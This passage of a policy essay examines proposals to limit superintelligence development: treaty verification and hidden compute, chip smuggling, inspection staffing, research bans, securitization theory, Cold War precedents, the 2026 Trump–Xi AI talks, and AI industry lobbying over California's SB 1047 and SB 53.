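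To find hidden sites, the draft relies on spies, whistleblowers with a right to asylum, and "challenge inspections" of suspicious places. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this mechanism, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, but no country has ever requested one. Using the veto would look suspicious, but having one is a strange weakness in a treaty for countries that don't trust each other.

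The last step is responding to cheating. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate to disrupting the project by other means. Plan A would put some Chinese data centres in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, so that each side could quickly destroy the other's compute. Friedman warns that this could tempt a country to attack or seize the data centres during a false alarm. Plan A would also eventually let both governments halt the declared chips remotely, which would be a much safer threat but wouldn't work on hidden chips.

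### What the missing 1.5% could train

Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The 1.5% they would miss is near the pessimistic end of its range. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could secretly divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute if it ran the operation well and started a year before the deal. The Plan A team says its members had differing intuitions about hidden projects and that it remains quite uncertain.

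Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of 15 million is 225,000 chips. The table uses MIRI's assumption that each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 225,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's ceiling | 10²⁴ | 75 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 day |
| Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 26 days |
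| Aguirre's ceiling | 10²⁷ | 51 days |

A real secret project would take longer than these times, which assume that all the chips work together at one site. Such a site would need roughly 300 megawatts if the chips were H100s, and foreign intelligence would very probably find it. The project would need at least 23 sites to keep each one below 10,000 chips, and training across distant sites is slow. But Epoch's data implied that the stock of chips was more than tripling each year, in which case 1.5% of it would be about 750,000 chips by the end of 2026.

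The missing chips could therefore be used to exceed either ceiling, yet Plan A expects them to take more than a decade to become dangerous. Both claims can be true because Plan A uses "dangerous" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Getting there would take years of experiments as well as large training runs. When a reader asked why a hidden project would need over ten years to do what open companies could have done in one, an author replied that compute largely determines the speed of progress. In the scenario's branch about a secret Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of what the rest of the world was using for AI research.

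The secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of what the headline figure of 1.5% would give it. The scenario has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that would be 3 million. A project with 3 million could well finish sooner. The estimate also depends on how many good ideas the hidden researchers can take from everyone else.

### The agencies that exist

The United States already tries to control where chips go. Since 2022 it has required export licences for the highest-performance chips and has refused them for China by default, as C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these rules with fewer than 600 people. Its budget, about $191 million in 2025 and roughly $235 million in 2026, also has to cover controls on goods such as aircraft parts and machine tools. In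 2025 one officer was responsible for export checks in Southeast Asia and Australia.

Smugglers have taken advantage of this. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites reports from six news outlets that together suggest smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Those chips alone could reach MIRI's ceiling in about five days. In another case, police in Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million.

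If Epoch's growth rate also held in 2025, the world had about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Smuggling 100,000 chips as fast as an H100 would have diverted about 2% of that total, more than Plan A expects to miss altogether. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, because Beijing had little reason to stop smugglers who were supplying Chinese companies, whereas under a treaty it would have promised to stop them. But if China decided to cheat, its government would be helping the smugglers.

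The usual model for international inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It has roughly 300 inspectors and a regular budget of a little over €400 million, more than a third of which pays for checking that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors cover more than 1,300 sites, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

A compute limit could need many more inspectors, because MIRI's draft calls for continuous monitoring. Suppose there are 500 large data centres, and two American and two Chinese inspectors must be on duty at each one at all times. It takes about five people to fill one post around the clock, so the treaty would need about 10,000 inspectors, more than thirty times as many as the IAEA has. At $200,000 each, they would cost $2 billion a year, about 0.3% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend on capital projects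 in 2026.

Ten thousand inspectors would not be extraordinary for a large government. The United States employs more than 7,000 people to inspect meat, poultry and eggs. Finding thousands who understand AI chips would be much harder, and so would getting each country to let the other's experts into its most valuable buildings. Friedman argues that state capacity is specific to the task. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but has little practice in opening sensitive sites to outsiders, while American officials have less power to direct companies. Plan A needs both governments to be good at directing companies and at opening sensitive sites.

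The IAEA's history also shows the risk of relying on inspections of declared sites. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear complex while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same complex. Inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Nuclear treaties have survived several such failures, but MIRI's treaty might not survive one, because MIRI's researchers think a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

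### What engineers still have to build

Much of the system would be ordinary administration, since governments already license exports, register factories and inspect dangerous sites. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules under which chipmakers must identify their customers, confirm their physical security and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that these rules, which accompanied a decision to sell some chips to China, attracted very little attention.

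The unproven part is checking what a data centre is doing without exposing company or military secrets. Nobody has shown that equipment for this works across the world's data centres against a government determined to fool it. Astral Codex Ten expects it to be ready within one or two years. MIRI's draft cites a 2024 estimate of two to five years for secure controls built into chips, but a year later MIRI knew of no significant progress towards them. Friedman reports that, by Plan A's own assessment, core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring had not started or was not on track. Plan A's scenario allows about three years to go from early prototypes to nearly complete coverage.

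Money isn't the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy prototypes. That work would be useful even to a government that hadn't decided on a treaty.

MIRI's draft has a fallback, which is to switch off chips that nobody can monitor. This needs very little new technology, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off. But it would also shut down permitted AI services that businesses and hospitals rely on. If governments signed a treaty before the monitoring equipment was ready, they would have to accept either weaker checks or a much higher economic cost.

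### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes nearly 4,000 today. Dangerous training might eventually fit on consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues don't think governments should monitor even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone saved about as much compute as two years of typical progress. The threefold estimate dates from 2024, before AI did much of the research itself, so it may now be too low.

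Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as compute, though they admit that this is "normally a bad idea". A technical body would ban some work and monitor the rest. Approved training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on a list. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

Plan A instead requires companies to publish their algorithms. This would remove much of the profit from discovering better ones and let governments steer progress towards larger training runs, which inspectors can see. But people running hidden projects could read the publications too. In an example from the debate over the AI Futures Project's plan, researchers discover how AI can learn on the job from small amounts of data, and companies everywhere quickly notice. Any covert project would then get the discovery without doing the research.

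The authors accept that ideas will spread, but they rely on chips not spreading. As the open projects get more compute, a hidden project with a fixed number of chips falls further behind, which makes cheating less dangerous. But Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could redirect this huge stock of compute to the race for superintelligence if the treaty collapsed. An AI Futures Project author argues that the arrangement would still be a significant improvement on the status quo, even if countries had to settle hard cases imperfectly, one at a time.

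Publication would also be very hard to impose. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR employee, calls it "a very tall order", because it would wipe out some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and give away much of the American lead over China. The essay predicts a more limited system in which outside auditors see the research.

### Policing research

MIRI's research ban is probably the weakest part of its plan, because a small group with a new idea may need only ordinary computers, without the power lines and cooling equipment of a large data centre. Scher and colleagues reply that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. In their draft, they estimate that around 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies. Governments would interview people who had worked on banned topics, track where they worked and place auditors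 in risky organizations.

Governments could also pay AI researchers to do other work. After the Cold War, an international centre in Moscow funded peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists to make them less tempted to sell their knowledge. Most AI researchers would probably obey a ban if breaking it meant losing their jobs and their chance to publish. That would slow progress considerably, but someone might still make a breakthrough.

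Counting researchers also misses research done by AI. In their draft's notes, Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence. That assumption is much weaker at the end of 2026, because companies increasingly use AI to develop better AI. Inspectors would have to check what existing models were working on, which Scher and colleagues describe as much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

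### Surveillance and liberty

Some critics of Plan A said that tracking every AI chip would amount to a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's essay compares the plan's chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and most other people hardly notice. Similarly, the chip rules would mostly affect chip factories and the owners of large data centres. Training one frontier model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, so governments could leave those alone for now. If production of these devices doubled, which could happen by the mid-2030s, governments following Plan A would tax them or require designs that can't train AI.

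The essay acknowledges that Plan A's ban on new open models after 2030 would be a real loss of freedom. It also warns that a less idealistic government might ban open models without making companies publish their algorithms, which would give a few companies even more power.

The comparison with medicines is persuasive for chips but doesn't cover MIRI's research ban, under which governments would monitor scientists because of what they know. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present race threatens liberty more because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest three safeguards: narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. Joint control would make it harder for one government to misuse the inspections against another. It would do less to protect a researcher whose own government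 was using the ban to silence critics, since the other members might not object as long as nobody was building superintelligence.

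## Does treating AI as a security threat bring restraint or racing?

Governments don't normally track every advanced chip or interview scientists about what they are working on. They are most likely to accept such measures when they believe the country's survival is at stake, so many advocates of limits describe superintelligence as a security threat. But officials who believe them may decide to build superintelligence first.

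### How something becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually a political leader, claims that something threatens the survival of a nation or of something else people value. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take exceptional measures that people would otherwise reject. After the September 11 attacks, for instance, President Bush declared a war on terror, and within seven weeks Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance.

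The theory describes how people come to treat something as a threat, whether or not it is one. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* compares claiming that something is a threat to raising a bet, because the claim has drawbacks even when it succeeds. One drawback is that emergencies cut ordinary debate short, which is why Wæver generally wanted "less security, more politics".

Security language doesn't reliably win people over. In a 2012 study, Teresa Myers and colleagues had Americans read about climate change as an environmental, public health or national security issue. The security version could anger people who already doubted climate change. In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that one strong way of framing an issue could shift opinion by itself, but that two strong opposing frames largely cancelled out. Neither study was about AI. But Americans hear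 both that AI could escape control and that China could win the AI race, so each message probably moves them less than it would alone.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that people resist frightening claims about technology they use themselves, because they can compare the claims with their own experience. Almost nobody has experience of secret military laboratories, so if the prediction is right, moving AI development into them would make it easier for officials to persuade the public of whatever threat they described.

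### When humanity is the thing in danger

Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritization for claims that something larger than a nation, such as civilization or humanity, is under threat. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why great powers so often fail to act on these claims. The abstract of his dissertation, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, notes that no world government can speak or act for humanity, so the great powers decide how to respond. Their leaders hear two competing stories. In one, a danger threatens everyone and countries should face it together. In the other, the nation is in danger, mainly from its rivals.

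Sears thought three conditions decide which story prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the people promoting each story have at home, and what leaders believe about the threat. In Washington, most of these conditions currently favour the national story. AI could change the balance of power quickly, and Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Influence at home is more mixed, because heads of AI companies who used to warn about China also called for a slowdown in September.

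Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far. But macrosecuritization is a demanding standard, and governments agreed on large cuts to nuclear arsenals without ever putting humanity first. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads today, down from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. A plan for inspections or a hotline could succeed in the same way, whereas a worldwide halt to superintelligence would need something much closer to what Sears had in mind.

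A government can also claim to speak for humanity in order to gain power. Vuori notes that such claims can give moral weight to narrow interests. Responding to Sears, Hobson and Corry ask in the subtitle of *Existential security* (2023) whether existential security means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power".

### Two arguments about the same fear

The argument that security framing leads to restraint runs roughly like this:

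1. Limits on superintelligence would be expensive, and ordinary politics is too slow or too weak to impose them.
2. Governments will bear high costs and use unusual powers against a threat to survival.
3. A superintelligence that nobody can control threatens every country, including the one that builds it.
4. Leaders who understand this will use those powers to stop anyone from building it.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes nearly this argument in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He points out that a nuclear weapon can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries to ban it everywhere, because he thinks no state gains from a technology that nobody controls.

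The argument that it leads to racing starts from the same fear:

1. Armies and intelligence agencies exist to protect one country from others.
2. When they hear that a technology could decide their country's survival, they want to have it before their enemies do.
3. Safety rules take time, so they start to look like help for the enemy.
4. The enemy sees the effort, can't be sure what it is for, and speeds up too.
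5. Both countries reach dangerous AI sooner and with less care.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) supports the third step. It argues that policymakers who treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because a choice that could have several reasonable answers becomes a question of survival.

Both sides accept that fear for survival gives governments energy and power. They disagree about how governments will use them, which depends largely on whether leaders think the danger comes from the technology or from the adversary. One test is whether they think the danger would remain if their own country built superintelligence first. Browne would say it would, while the investor Marc Andreessen, who has written that the greatest risk of AI is China winning global dominance, would presumably say it wouldn't.

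Someone can fear superintelligence in anyone's hands and still want to race, because they fear a rival would be more careless. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party at which members expressed both fears. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI, and then whether the United States might. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was safe. That same week he co-sponsored a bill to bar the federal government from using Chinese models. The ban is far easier to turn into law than the safety requirement, because it requires little of American companies.

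### Three cases from the Cold War

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

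Baruch spoke about humanity, but the two sides' terms show that they saw each other as the danger. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and settle inspections later. The Americans would not give up their only protection against cheating. During the talks, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific and passed a law that stopped it from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Better language might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme and may never have accepted foreign inspectors.

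The American reaction to Sputnik is the clearest example of fear of a rival. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Americans realized that similar rockets could carry nuclear warheads to their cities. Within a year Congress had created NASA and voted roughly a billion dollars for education, especially in science, mathematics and foreign languages, and the Pentagon had set up the research agency that became DARPA. This response shows that the American government can build state capacity quickly. But the same fear also convinced many politicians that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the United States was well ahead, but the country still built hundreds more missiles.

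The outcome was different for biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon gave them up without waiting for any other country, saying that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, opened for signature in 1972. Nixon's advisers had told him that germs were unreliable weapons and added little to a nuclear arsenal, while poorer countries might find them useful. The United States therefore had little to lose by giving them up, which made it easy to see the technology itself as the danger.

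Distrust still damaged the agreement. The convention had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

These cases fit Sears's theory, but he developed it partly from atomic control and the Biological Weapons Convention, so they aren't an independent test of it. Military usefulness explains the outcomes about as well. Governments kept the bombs and missiles they thought they needed and gave up biological weapons, which they thought they could do without. If usefulness decided the outcomes, AI looks much more like nuclear weapons than biological ones, and better framing would help only a little.

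### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The commission that advised Congress in 2024 to start a "Manhattan Project" for AGI saw the adversary as the main danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes its call for a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission also wanted long-term contracts for the leading AI companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. Congress had set it up to study the security effects of trade with China, which helps explain why it saw AI mainly as a question about China.

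Congress hasn't created the programme, but the idea of a race became official policy. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan titled "Winning the Race". *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticizes the plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that the story of an AI race between the United States and China began as "a fiction" and in important ways remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the core of his argument, which is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the strong version of the race story comes almost entirely from the West. The race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies, and many of the people who talk about a race with China stand to gain from investment or looser rules.

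That last point is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it doesn't show the claim is false. Outsiders also know little about what China's leaders privately want. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". American talk of a race could help change that. Reuters has reported that Beijing told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, which suggests Chinese officials have begun to see AI researchers as an asset to guard from a rival.

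Describing AI as a security threat can also lead governments to control their own companies. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China. It finds that the Chinese state treats AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and responds with comprehensive regulation. This regulation is a kind of restraint, but a government worried about stability could still accept a very powerful AI that obeyed it.

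### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to see AI "through a national security lens", and they argue that rivalry itself can lead to restraint. China would have reason to sabotage an all-out American attempt to build superintelligence, whether it expected the Americans to lose control of the AI or to keep it. American leaders who foresaw this would have good reason not to start.

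If this works, leaders only have to believe that a rival could stop them, whether or not they agree that the technology is the danger. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that each country make clear in advance how it would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see enough of what happens inside them.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in an important respect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Here, a country would threaten to attack a research project whose progress is hard to judge, so bad intelligence could lead it to strike too early or too late, and it might also decide not to strike at all. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

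Rendall and colleagues add that a race could make war more likely even if nobody reached superintelligence. If leaders feared that AI would soon let a rival find their submarines and mobile missiles, they might be quicker to fire in a crisis, whether or not the fear was justified. A scheme that depends on leaders watching each other nervously therefore has to keep them from becoming so afraid that they fire sooner.

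Hendrycks and colleagues also advise countries to adopt AI weapons and manufacture their own chips. A defence ministry could easily follow that advice and neglect the rest of the strategy. Alexandr Wang, one of Hendrycks's two co-authors, has been a prominent promoter of the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names him among the technology leaders who had argued for years that America must beat China at all costs.

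### What Trump and Xi agreed

The meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in the autumn of 2026 are the best recent evidence of how the two governments see the danger of AI. In September the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials from the two countries had just held talks on AI, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public.

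Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His statement treats the technology itself as the danger. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The White House now calls all AI "super intelligence", so that discussion may have had little to do with machines that outperform people at nearly everything.

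Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim a day later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". Such a promise would be broader than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account doesn't mention the promise, and neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

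Bessent said competition wouldn't affect the agreement. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. So the fear of China led to binding rules, whereas the fear of losing human control led to statements and a channel for talks.

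This comparison is a little unfair to the talks, because a government can restrict its own exports in a day, whereas an agreement with a rival takes years. Chip limits also slow part of the world's AI development and could be traded away in a later deal. Vuori finds that China tends to use the language of global danger to ease its relations with other great powers and to keep a consistent story about its own role in the world. Xi could therefore mean what he said about human control and still not intend to let inspectors into Chinese data centres.

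A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would leave both countries free to build superintelligence. It would still be useful, because generals themselves don't want a machine to start a war by mistake. Each side would be protecting itself from its own weapons, and governments can make agreements of that kind while still seeing each other as threats.

### Plans that depend on security officials

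Leopold Aschenbrenner's government project relies most on the security establishment, since he expects its officials to be the first to take AI seriously and to start the project in order to beat China. If they saw China as the only danger, the project might start sooner and get more money, but it would be less likely to use any of its lead to work on safety. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests they would favor racing over restraint, because the military pushed for fewer limits.

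The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on intelligence agencies to watch rivals and make threats of sabotage believable. It can work even between quite hostile countries, but it would fail if one country became confident that it could hide or protect its data centres, because that country could then race without fearing sabotage.

MIRI's treaty and *AI 2040: Plan A* need presidents to make the deal and security agencies to help check it. Suppose American analysts see unusual electricity use near a Chinese factory. If they consider superintelligence a shared danger, they might ask for an inspection and wait for the result, but if they consider China the danger, they have every reason to report probable cheating. Chinese analysts would treat American factories the same way. Both plans could reduce this risk by giving joint teams of inspectors the first look at suspicious evidence,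 although neither government would give up its own spies.

ControlAI depends less on security officials because it lobbies legislators, but it can't choose which part of its message they act on. A legislator who hears that superintelligence threatens national security could vote to license American developers or to keep more chips from China. Restricting chips is popular in both parties and lets American laboratories carry on as before. Browne's proposal is harder to misuse in this way because he asks Britain to ban superintelligence on its own soil first, which an official who wants to win a race can't easily present as a step towards winning it.

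## Industry lobbying and regulatory capture

The companies these plans would restrain can lobby the legislators and officials who would have to restrain them. Critics often say this results in regulatory capture, which *Brainrot* (2026) defines as a process that directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of particular groups.

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, because a rule can be worth millions to a few companies while costing each customer too little to fight over. Stigler thought industries especially valued rules that keep out new competitors. In one of his tests, he found that American states in the 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for lorries where lorries competed most directly with railways.

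Later writers have described several ways for this to happen.

| Channel | How it works | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Donors help politicians who agree with them and attack those who don't | Campaign groups funded by AI companies and investors in the 2026 midterms |
| Jobs | Officials come from the industry or hope to work in it | Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the AI company Mistral while it fought EU rules |
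| Information | Officials know mainly what companies tell them, or get more material than anyone else can check | Developers help to design the government's tests of their models |
| Shared ways of thinking | Officials come to treat the industry's assumptions as common sense | The belief that America can't slow down because of China |

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture doesn't have to be corrupt. It adds that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. Those groups will lobby too, and an AI regulator could end up protecting them from competition.

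Lobbying can fail to influence policy. It can also improve a law, because companies sometimes know that a rule won't work. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore set a demanding standard for alleging capture. The accuser should be able to say what policy would have served the public and show that the industry deliberately moved policy away from it.

People disagree about which AI lobbying counts as regulatory capture. Someone who thinks the danger of AI is exaggerated will see capture when Anthropic supports safety rules, while someone who fears superintelligence will see it when OpenAI's investors fight them. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, takes the first view. He thinks large companies didn't need to capture the proposed rules because they had originated them.

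### What policy experts have seen

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what capture of American AI policy would look like, which companies were influencing it, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily.

Fifteen of the 17 described agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, for instance through research funding, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven said that officials defer to the industry because of its prestige, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

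The interviews are good evidence of how the industry tries to exert influence, but weaker evidence that it succeeds, because the study didn't compare laws before and after companies lobbied on them. The study also interviewed only seventeen people, before AI companies and investors began spending heavily on elections. But if the experts are right about agenda-setting, much of the industry's influence comes before there is a bill to lobby on, and spending records wouldn't show it.

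### Lobbyists and campaign money

OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Their combined total is slightly less than the $5.9 million Meta spent in the third quarter alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million from 11 technology companies and their trade associations between January and March.

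These sums show that the frontier developers expect policy to matter much more to them than it did a year earlier. The sums are small for companies that spend billions on data centres, but the companies could still be influential, since a meeting with a senator's staff costs almost nothing.

The AI industry spends more on elections than on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to campaign groups before the midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

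Leading the Future and Public First are rival political networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic, although Anthropic says its own donation can't be used on elections.

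The AI super PAC networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, over 40% of what the networks spent on all the primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

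Leading the Future defeated a candidate it opposed, but the voters chose another supporter of AI safety. Hostile advertising worth $8 million might frighten a legislator who is thinking of sponsoring a similar law, but $15 million of support might encourage them.

The industry did badly in November. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". By Sledge's count in late October, the networks had put only about 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, but Democrats had a good year, so the losses are weak evidence about the effect of the money.

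Election defeats can reduce a lobby's influence. The AI groups copied the cryptocurrency industry, which took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, but he won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that much of the crypto groups' power came from lawmakers' fear of them. The AI groups, which never had a comparable victory, probably have even less of this power for now.

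### California's two bills

California is a better test of industry influence, because its legislature passed a strong bill in 2024 and a weaker one in 2025. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue a company whose model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill.

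Anthropic, the company most sympathetic to the bill, helped to weaken it by asking for changes, several of which legislators adopted. They dropped a proposed new agency and limited the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had happened. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said that a law covering only the most expensive models could miss smaller dangerous ones and give the public a false sense of security. DeepSeek's cheap model soon made his objection to regulating by cost look stronger. But the bill's narrow coverage was a weak reason to leave the largest models without any binding rules, and Newsom knew how much the technology industry mattered to California.

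Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It leaves out the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

Industry opposition very probably helped to produce the weaker law, but it wasn't the only cause. Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and their report emphasized transparency. Calling the result regulatory capture requires showing that SB 1047 was the better law. People who think outside checks are essential would consider it better, although almost nobody had tested such checks on AI in 2024.

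### Preemption

The industry's main aim in Washington has been preemption, a national law that overrides state laws. Companies argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow and that small firms would suffer most. This is a reasonable argument for a national law at least as strong as the state laws it replaces, but overriding state laws without replacing them would be deregulation.

In 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies that wanted these laws overridden still needed Congress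 to act.

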